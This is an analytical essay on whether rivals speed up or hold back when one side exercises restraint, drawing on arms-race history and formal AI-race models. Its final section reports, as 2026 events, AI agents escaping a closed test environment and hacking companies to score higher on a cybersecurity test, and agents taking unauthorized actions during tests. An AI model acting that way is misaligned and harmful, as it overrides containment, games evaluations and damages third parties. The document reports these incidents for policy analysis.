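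He thinks the belief rests on two mistakes. It treats America's opponents as one group, although they have different resources, histories and rivals. China, for instance, also has to think about India, Russia and Japan. The belief also assumes that opponents can change more easily than the United States, although their own traditions, organisations and tight budgets limit them too. Al-Qaeda and the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, used irregular methods before the Gulf War of 1991 made American conventional superiority obvious, so that superiority can't have driven them to adopt those methods. Meanwhile, China was building a more modern conventional force. Echevarria noted plans for two Chinese aircraft carriers by 2015. China had one by then and three by the end of 2025.

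One of Echevarria's cases supports the opposite conclusion. Before 2006 the Israeli army had shifted its training and purchases from conventional war towards counterterrorism. When it fought Hezbollah in Lebanon that year, it found that it needed its conventional skills, and it shifted back. Echevarria uses this to show that armies return to their traditional methods. But Israel had prepared for a different kind of war from the one it fought, and it changed direction twice within a few years.

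Luttwak has a good reply to much of this. Echevarria took the preparation paradox from Pentagon documents, so refuting it does not refute *Strategy*. A general also has to allow for the enemy's response whether the bad road is a paradox or a trade-off. Echevarria concedes that it would be surprising if success consistently bred success, and he calls the likely reactions to outstanding success "remarkably predictable". He also accepts that opponents can find American weaknesses without changing their whole way of fighting, as insurgents did by improving their roadside bombs.

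The preparation paradox can be partly true even when no opponent changes. Suppose a country has twelve potential enemies, ten with conventional armies and two guerrilla movements. If it becomes so strong in conventional war that the ten never attack, every war it fights will be against guerrillas. Its generals may feel they prepared for the wrong war, even though their preparations prevented wars with the other ten enemies.

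This reply supports the claim that opponents react. It gives less support to the claim that success tends to reverse, because it doesn't rule out Echevarria's other explanations for the campaigns Luttwak cites. For example, an army may have halted because a politician ordered it to, not because it had reached a culminating point.

### What would count against the theory

Luttwak allows two exceptions that make his theory hard to refute. The first is that a course of action will tend to turn into its opposite "unless the logic of strategy is outweighed by some exogenous change", meaning one from outside the contest. The second is that resistance to a rising power has its own culminating point, so if the power grows fast enough, its neighbours submit. Luttwak can therefore count a rising power's failure as support for his theory and attribute its success to one of these exceptions. For example,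 the United States took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848, and no lasting coalition formed to stop its expansion, but Luttwak could say that its neighbours were already too weak to resist.

The theory becomes testable if analysts define its exceptions before they know the result. In 2012, for example, an analyst could have written down which countries were strong enough to resist China, which outside events would excuse a failed forecast, and how much the coalition's military spending should rise for each increase in China's. The theory would be in doubt if many rising powers kept expanding for decades while their rivals' responses stayed proportionate or shrank, and none of the listed events had occurred. A single case would not be enough, since Luttwak claims only a tendency.

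Luttwak gives no method for predicting when a reaction will come or how large it will be. The Allies answered the German torpedo in sixteen days, while the great powers took more than a decade to reach the peak of their reliance on nuclear weapons. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books adds that statesmen can move the culminating point, for instance by correctly judging how their adversaries will react.

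Luttwak's warning encourages leaders to stop early if they have no estimate of where the turning point lies, and stopping early can also be a mistake. The same reviewer suggests that the Allies may have stopped too early in 1918, when they accepted an armistice before invading Germany and left many Germans unconvinced that their country had lost. In the invented arms example, a country that stops at 100 units gives up as much as one that carries on to 300.

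## When does a move set off a spiral, and when does restraint invite exploitation?

Luttwak's advice to stop early works best if rivals ease off when a country does, but they may instead use the pause to get ahead. Researchers have studied both responses mostly in arms races, where guessing a rival's response wrong can lead to war.

### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, it often makes other states less safe, even if it doesn't intend to attack them. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces it to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. A government may be sure that its neighbour is peaceful today, but it can't be sure that the neighbour will be peaceful in ten years, or guarantee that its own successors will be. So it buys tanks. The neighbour sees that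 the tanks could cross the border, buys some too, and begins to think of the first country as an enemy, even though both would have been content with the old border and fewer tanks.

The dilemma is milder when weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. A country that builds bunkers along its border frightens its neighbours less than one that buys tanks.

Jervis also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which reassurance fails even though both sides would give up the chance to expand in return for safety. If each country feels safe only when its army is larger than the other's, the two cannot feel safe at the same time. Better communication would not help, because neither side has misunderstood the other.

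### Two ways to misjudge an opponent

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of how states bring on the conflicts they want to avoid. The MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises both.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two countries with only a minor quarrel can end up at war this way, so the remedy is conciliation.

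In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession and expects better behaviour in return, but the other state concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other doesn't believe it and goes too far. The remedy in this model is to stand firm from the start. The usual example is Hitler, who gained the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia, at Munich in 1938 and invaded Poland a year later, although Britain had promised to defend it.

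The handout lists four facts about the opponent and the dispute that help decide which remedy to use:

- **Aims.** An opponent that secretly wants more than it is asking for usually assumes that others have guessed this, so it reads a concession as weakness. Firmness is safest against such an opponent. But some aggressive states sincerely see themselves as victims, and threats may provoke them just as they would provoke a peaceful state.
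- **Legitimacy.** Giving back a village that your army seized last year tells the opponent little about what else you would give up. Giving it a province to which it has no claim suggests that you might give up others. Here too, the opponent's own view of its claim matters.
- **Strength.** A strong state is more likely to think that its threats produced the concession. A weak one is more likely to think that you accepted its case.
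- **What the concession adds to its power.** The Sudetenland contained most of Czechoslovakia's border fortifications. Once Germany had them, it could take the rest of the country far more easily.

Leaders rarely know all this at the time. Good Authority, a political science site, cites Germany's naval build-up before the First World War as an example of threatening a state that was content with the status quo. Britain would have seen little need for a naval race if Germany had not provoked it. The site adds that leaders are prone both to conciliating opponents they should deter and to threatening those they should reassure.

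The handout gives several reasons why leaders fail to see that they have provoked another state. They tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and that the other side knows it, so they see its anger as unprovoked. Schoolbooks leave out the harm their own country has done to others. And some leaders believe that states usually give in to threats, when resistance is more likely.

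An opponent's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is acting from fear or greed, because either can lead to the same action. Jervis gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seems to have wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western powers in Berlin. That looks aggressive, but he wanted the pressure mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which look like defensive aims.

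Jervis suggests that a state unsure of its opponent can adopt an unmistakably defensive posture, guard against exploitation, and show that it will answer both friendship and hostility in kind. If the opponent turns out to be aggressive, conciliation will still have put the state in some danger.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, expressed the spiral in mathematics. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his two equations, one for each country:

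dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is country A's stock of arms and y is country B's. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's stock is growing. On the right are three terms:

- **ky** is A's reaction to B's arms. The more B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A reacts.
- **−ax** is what Richardson called fatigue. The arms A already has are a burden, which slows further building.
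- **g** is grievance, the part of A's building that depends on neither stock. It is positive if A resents B and negative if A feels goodwill.

The letters l, b and h do the same work for B.

The stocks stop changing when both rates are zero. Rearranging the equations then gives each side's reaction function, a rule for its response to any action by the other:

x = (k/a)y + g/a

y = (l/b)x + h/b

If B adds one unit, A eventually wants k/a more units, and B wants l/b more for each of those. The responses die out if (k/a) × (l/b) is less than 1, which is the same as **ab > kl**. This stability condition means that fatigue must outweigh reaction. If kl is larger than ab and both sides have grievances, each round of responses is bigger than the last and both stocks grow without limit.

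Suppose a and b are 1, g and h are 10, and k and l are 0.5. Then ab is 1, kl is 0.25, and both countries settle at 20 units. If k and l rise to 1.5, kl is 2.25. From 20 units each, both countries start building at 1.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 20 units a year, and the rate keeps rising. If k and l are exactly 1, the countries are in a deep security dilemma because each wants 10 units more than the other has. The equations then have no solution at which both stop building.

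In the stable case, a country that scraps half its weapons but changes nothing else will rebuild them, and both countries will return to 20 units. Even if both scrapped everything, each would start rearming at 10 units a year, because the grievances would remain. A lasting reduction requires a change in grievance, fatigue or the strength of the reaction.

Richardson applied his model to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model predicts for an unstable race. But Smith points out that spending would also grow this way if each country's arms industry were pushing it up at home, or if both sides were responding to a third party. Most reviews of the research have found little evidence that stable equations of this kind describe real military spending. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most rivals from 1962 to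 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both went nuclear.

Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". But governments sometimes adopt such rules deliberately. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a navy as large as the next two largest navies combined.

### The same restraint, opposite responses

Richardson took k and l to be positive, so in his model a lasting cut by one side always makes the other want fewer arms. Economists would call the two countries' efforts in this model strategic complements, meaning that each side wants to do more when the other does more, and less when the other does less. Efforts can also be strategic substitutes, where more effort by one side makes the other want to do less. For example, a small navy may give up a race it has no hope of winning, and start building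 again once the leader cuts back.

The stable example above is a case of complements, with x = 0.5y + 10 and y = 0.5x + 10. For substitutes, let x = 30 − 0.5y and y = 30 − 0.5x. In both cases, each side has 20 units at equilibrium. Now suppose A wants 10 fewer units, whatever B has. A's constant falls from 10 to 0 with complements and from 30 to 20 with substitutes.

| | A's arms | B's arms | Total |
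|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After A's cut, before B responds | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| After all responses, if efforts are complements | 6.67 | 13.33 | 20 |
| After all responses, if efforts are substitutes | 6.67 | 26.67 | 33.33 |

A makes the same decision in both cases and ends up with the same number of arms. If efforts are complements, B cuts too, and the total falls by 20 units, twice the direct effect, so the offset is −100%. If they are substitutes, B builds, which offsets 33% of the direct effect. A then ends up 20 units behind B, compared with 6.67 with complements. So a rival that follows a cut may still cut by less, and a country that needs equality would be dissatisfied with either result.

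The two countries can also respond differently from each other. Suppose A is fearful and follows the first function from the complements case (x = 0.5y + 10), while B is an opportunist and follows the second function from the substitutes case (y = 30 − 0.5x). They again start at 20 units each. When A's constant falls from 10 to 0, B builds more, which frightens A into restoring part of its cut. A ends at 12 units and B at 24. The total falls by 4 units, so 60% of A's initial 10-unit cut is offset.

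A planner has to find out the sign of B's reaction to know which row of the table applies, because A's good intentions don't reveal it. An AI company considering a unilateral slowdown has to do the same. The sign may also change with the size of the gap. A rival might match a small lead but give up on a large one, and straight-line functions like these can't represent that change.

### Did the superpowers react to each other?

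In September 1967 the American Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, argued that the nuclear arms race was a chain of reactions. He was discussing whether to build anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy defense of the whole United States would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough offensive missiles to cancel the advantage. In the terms used here, he expected an offset of about 100%.

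*Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes his more general claim that a nuclear build-up on either side will "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side", whatever the two governments intend.

Cautious planning made the arms race worse. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each. Part of the surplus came from planning for what he called the "worst plausible case", in which a surprise attack would destroy many of them. In 1962 he had privately advised President Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed and buy twice as many. Equally cautious Soviet planners would have had to treat the whole American force as a threat.

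Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, attacked this account in 1974 and extended his case in a 1976 essay, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009). Many arms controllers believed that the Pentagon routinely exaggerated Soviet plans and that the United States then built too much in response. Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that Secretaries of Defense had given Congress between 1962 and 1972. The midpoint of the forecast range was too high in only two of the 51, and the top of the range reached the true figure in only nine.

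He also found that the forecasts of land-based missiles got worse over time, although a careless comparison of totals made them seem to improve. Suppose an analyst predicts each year that a rival will add 10 missiles, but the rival adds 100. In the tenth year the analyst predicts a total of 910 and the rival reaches 1,000, so the forecast looks 91% accurate even though the analyst predicted only a tenth of that year's increase.

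American spending did not spiral upward either. In 1976 dollars, the budget for strategic forces fell from $32.6 billion in 1952 to $7.7 billion in 1976. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States could hardly be racing if its spending was going down. He also thought the forecasters had gone wrong by relying on the theory of action and reaction. They assumed that the Soviet Union, knowing the United States would respond, would not try to catch up, so they saw no need for the United States to do more.

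Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against routine exaggeration after the early 1960s and against an ever-growing American budget. They are weaker evidence against the idea that rivals react to each other's arms. In Richardson's equations, B responds to the arms that A has, so B can go on building for years after A has stopped. American plans also did not always rest on the published forecasts. In a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara reported that the Soviet Union was deploying protected missiles faster than the intelligence forecast, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case on which the American programme was based. Planners can underestimate an opponent in their forecasts and still add a large margin for safety.

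The missile build-ups of the late 1960s are better evidence against McNamara's "necessarily". American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes how the American build-up began to level off in 1965, partly because of the cost of the Vietnam War, while the Soviet Union began a massive expansion. In 1968 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 858. The Soviet Union went on to build about 50% more than the American total. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense, observed that the Soviets built up both when the United States did and when it slowed down. If he was right, the Soviet reaction function was nearly flat over that period, and American restraint neither encouraged nor discouraged the build-up.

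But the Soviet Union started far behind, so it may have been reacting to the earlier American build-up. The American pause was also incomplete, because from 1970 the United States fitted many of its missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target.

The United States installed those warheads partly in reaction to the Soviet Union and partly for domestic reasons. American officials justified them as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, but the United States went on installing them after a 1972 treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites. The military also wanted to hit more targets, and the programme's supporters did not want to give it up.

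Domestic politics helps explain McNamara's 1967 speech too. After warning against a heavy missile defence, he announced a light one against China. *The Wrong Race*, a press comment from the time, pointed out that he had told the Senate in January that this decision could wait, and had since produced no new evidence of a Chinese threat. Political pressure for some kind of defence had grown in the meantime. Former Soviet officials told a Pentagon contractor around the end of the Cold War that their arms industry had used its influence to build more weapons than the armed forces had asked for.

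Even so, rivals do react to each other. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed, but noted that each superpower regarded the other as its main adversary and followed its weapons programmes obsessively. An arms industry can also sell a missile more easily when the enemy has just built one. Yet Jervis concluded that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recalls in his *Introduction* to an appreciation of Jervis's work. Rivals can therefore react to each other often even when mutual fear is not the main cause of their contest.

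### One cut that the rival matched and one that it did not

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for a treaty. Eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads within a few years, much faster than negotiated cuts usually happen.

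Bush's announcement only partly explains Gorbachev's response. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both governments worried about who would end up with the warheads spread across its republics. Gorbachev had good reason to bring them back to Russia whatever Bush did. The American move gave him political cover and an assurance that the United States would not take advantage. Neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises.

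Restraint had a different result with biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced them and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

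The Soviet programme was decades old by 1969, and some of it would have continued anyway, so its expansion may not be the plain exploitation it appears to be. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he moved to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American work had gone underground. If the leaders who approved the expansion thought so too, they were reacting to a programme that no longer existed, and American restraint could not have reassured them. The treaty provided no inspections that might have convinced doubters that the work had stopped.

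Nixon's advisers had prepared for the possibility that other countries would keep biological weapons. They considered these weapons unreliable on the battlefield and expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. The Soviet Union did exploit the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States had given up a weapon it did not think it needed.

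## What do formal models of AI races predict about rivals' responses?

Richardson assumed how each country would react and worked out what would follow. Economists and political scientists who model AI races instead specify what each side wants, knows and can do, then look for an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. In these models, whether a rival speeds up, carries on or stops when one side slows depends on those assumptions.

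### Racing without seeing the others' choices

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later researchers usually start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

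If two teams know both capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the other team can beat a leader with safety s only by choosing a safety level more than Δ lower. Winning this way is worth just under s − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It will accept defeat only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader's safety can be no higher than Δ/e.

At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If it chose 0.5 instead, its rival would win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and the risk would rise to slightly over 80%. The leader's extra caution would increase the danger to everyone because the rival would rather risk disaster than lose. Halving the enmity would let the leader double its safety level to 0.6.

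If the teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. The team also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and now runs a greater risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if that value is 1 or more, the teams take full precautions.

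For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capability matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | Capability matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In the first case, ignorant teams take full precautions, so knowledge can only add risk. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In the second case, it is safer for teams to know both capabilities than only their own, because some teams discover that they have a comfortable lead.

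The model shows that knowing a rival's capability can be dangerous. But because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, the model does not show what happens when a team sees its rival slow down.

### When a rival can see you stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other. Each firm develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Further development by either firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

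Eventually the risk becomes so high that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. If one firm stops at that point, the other sees it and stops too. Both firms know this, so neither goes any further. The result depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops and trusting the other to act rationally. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to continue, which makes the firms' efforts strategic complements.

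Firms may still stop late. In one example, they stop at the technology level t where β + γ/2 = λ₀e^(κt). The left side is the proportional rate at which a firm's profit grows if it continues and its rival doesn't, and the right side is the rate at which disasters occur at level t. γ measures how strongly a firm's market share depends on being ahead. With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, firms whose shares are fixed (γ = 0) stop at a level of about 1.0, where the disaster rate is 0.3. If γ is 1, they continue to about 3.5, where the rate is 0.8. Firms therefore accept much more danger before stopping when the prize goes mostly to the leader, even though each can see what the other is doing.

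A firm that stops racing loses ground until its rival notices. If detection takes too long, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it also reduces what each firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of that research. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. At intermediate risk, a safe pace and unlimited racing are both possible equilibria. When the risk is high, a safe pace is still an equilibrium, but unlimited racing is not.

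In one of their examples from the middle range, the leader slows to the safe pace while its follower races to catch up. The follower may then slow down as well, or it may race on. Both responses are consistent with the same profits and risks, and anyone watching the follower close the gap could not tell which was coming. A leader that expects the follower to race on never slows, because it would earn about 1.5% less by slowing first than by racing throughout.

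Secrecy makes the safe pace harder to sustain. If firms develop models internally for months before releasing them, one can build a large lead before the other knows it needs to respond. The earlier finding that knowledge can be dangerous applies to teams that choose only once, because learning that the race is close tempts them to take more risk. A firm has a reason to hold back if it expects its rival to see and respond to its next move.

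### How the size of the lead matters

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add the option of waiting for a safer technology. Each of two states has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both can see, and at level 3 the technology is safe. In each period, a state either uses the technology or waits and perhaps learns more. Below level 3, choosing a more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

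When the leader waits, the laggard may catch up. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits too, and catching up increases the danger. If they are very hostile and the laggard's technology is good enough, it gambles because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then makes it more careful, because it can match its earlier performance with a version it understands better, or hope to reach level 3 first. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader always takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller.

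States can also respond to safety research by taking more risks. In one of the low-enmity examples, both states use their most powerful version at once if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither uses it. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

Stafford and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which an accident harms only the state that causes it. States then have one less reason to hurry, because they no longer need to win before a reckless rival causes a disaster. But the main results still hold, because a state that fears losing still has a reason to take risks.

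### How copying slows a rival down

A rival that copies the leader may slow down without wanting to. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader. In the model, copying contributes less as the gap closes.

Suppose two countries each advance 10 units a month, and the leader is 60 units ahead, which is a lead of six months. The follower gets 2 of its 10 units from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader halts, the follower at first still gains 10 units a month, but only 6 when the gap has halved and about 2 near the end. Gan's formula for the catch-up time is

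T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (8/60) and u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader halts (8/2 = 4). The result is about 12 months. A follower that did all its own research would catch up in six. The leader could also slow to 2 units a month without ever losing the lead, although the lead would shrink.

Gan uses a more detailed version to estimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by either country. The risk is 80% if both race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, cuts it to 29%, close to the 27% if both pause. But this assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes too, the risk is 79% even with a 24-month pause by both.

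The timing of a slowdown matters too. When Gan ignores the follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. When the follower races, the same ceiling raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most when AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up and has an equally dangerous system.

### Would equals rather call off the race?

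Evenly matched rivals may both prefer to cancel a race that neither can expect to win. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing and disaster are both worth 0, and racing carries a 20% risk of disaster. With equal chances of winning, the race is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to each side, so both would rather cancel if the status quo is worth more than 0.4. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the race is worth 0.72 to it and only 0.08 to its rival, so the leader would cancel only if the status quo is worth more than 0.72. On these assumptions, an agreement to cancel is easiest to reach when both sides have equal chances.

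But equals also have the most to gain by cheating. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find four possible outcomes:

- Both pause, because they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.
- Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe. This is most common near parity, where cutting corners is most likely to decide the winner.
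- Both would pause if they trusted the other to do so, and race otherwise.
- The leader pauses and the laggard races, because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built. The result depends most on the assumption that a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. If governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, each will pause whatever the other does.

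A mutual pause also lasts only if neither country gains by cheating later. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, because the cheat's expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 if it started two years later. Inspections frequent enough to catch it in time eventually cost more than the agreement is worth, and cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months.

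If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months from the start. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at Gan's main monitoring cost, but one is possible at half that cost. So parity may give both sides a reason to want an agreement, but they need cheap and fast inspections to keep it.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and assumed that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the same example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

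### A strategy that relies on sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy that relies almost entirely on how rivals are predicted to react. They argue that no great power would let another build superintelligence on its own, because the builder could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not attempt it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes relations between AI powers.

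Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM can work only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time and can disable it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability likewise depends on each side having enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Rivals must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service, and each government must believe that the others are ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, a clear escalation ladder, better cyberweapons, and data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They consider fortification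 impractical anyway, since an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI projects may become much harder to hack or sabotage. Missile strikes would then be the only threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. A government might also doubt that its rival would risk a war between nuclear powers to stop a computer program. The prediction also assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key open issue.

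Covert sabotage may delay a project without deterring it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to hide an attack. But a government that doesn't know it was attacked has no reason to expect another attack, and one that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. They also reject a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify it, although Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires rivals to see much of the same activity. They answer that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections.

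The historical record gives MAIM limited support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These attacks show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but Iran and North Korea continued theirs. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

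### What experiments have tested

Researchers have tested some of the simpler predictions on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their unsafe choices reflected early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as their appetite for risk. This fits the prediction that a competitor who is behind may take more risks, although the participants had far less at stake than governments do.

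The game did not test shared catastrophe, because a reckless player who loses harms nobody. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which AI models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people, gives the rules. The player with more progress wins a prize of 100, and only the winner can then suffer a setback.

Most evidence about real races concerns the models' inputs. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. They also cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, as a sign that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. But a poll of Americans is weak evidence of how the American or Chinese government would weigh that danger against losing a race.

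Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated that copying must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan did not measure this share. A direct test would require a leading developer to stop for several months while researchers tracked whether its followers slowed down as they got closer to it.

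## Do rivals speed up when one side slows AI development?

A direct test of Gan's model would require a leading AI developer to stop development for several months, and none has done so yet. But in the second half of 2026, American companies called for a slowdown and paused some of their work, and governments, customers and competitors responded.

### What the companies said and did

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to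 slow down because competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, but they were not yet asking anyone to use it. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The first pauses followed accidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then found it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. It would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

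In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for a wider pause. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车* ("Slamming on the Brakes"), reports that some of this work had already resumed but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause would delay later releases but not the next ones. OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

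Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. The company stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused training for several weeks in the environments it considered riskiest. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By 1 September it had resumed most of the training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

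On 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research itself, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the access of an employee.
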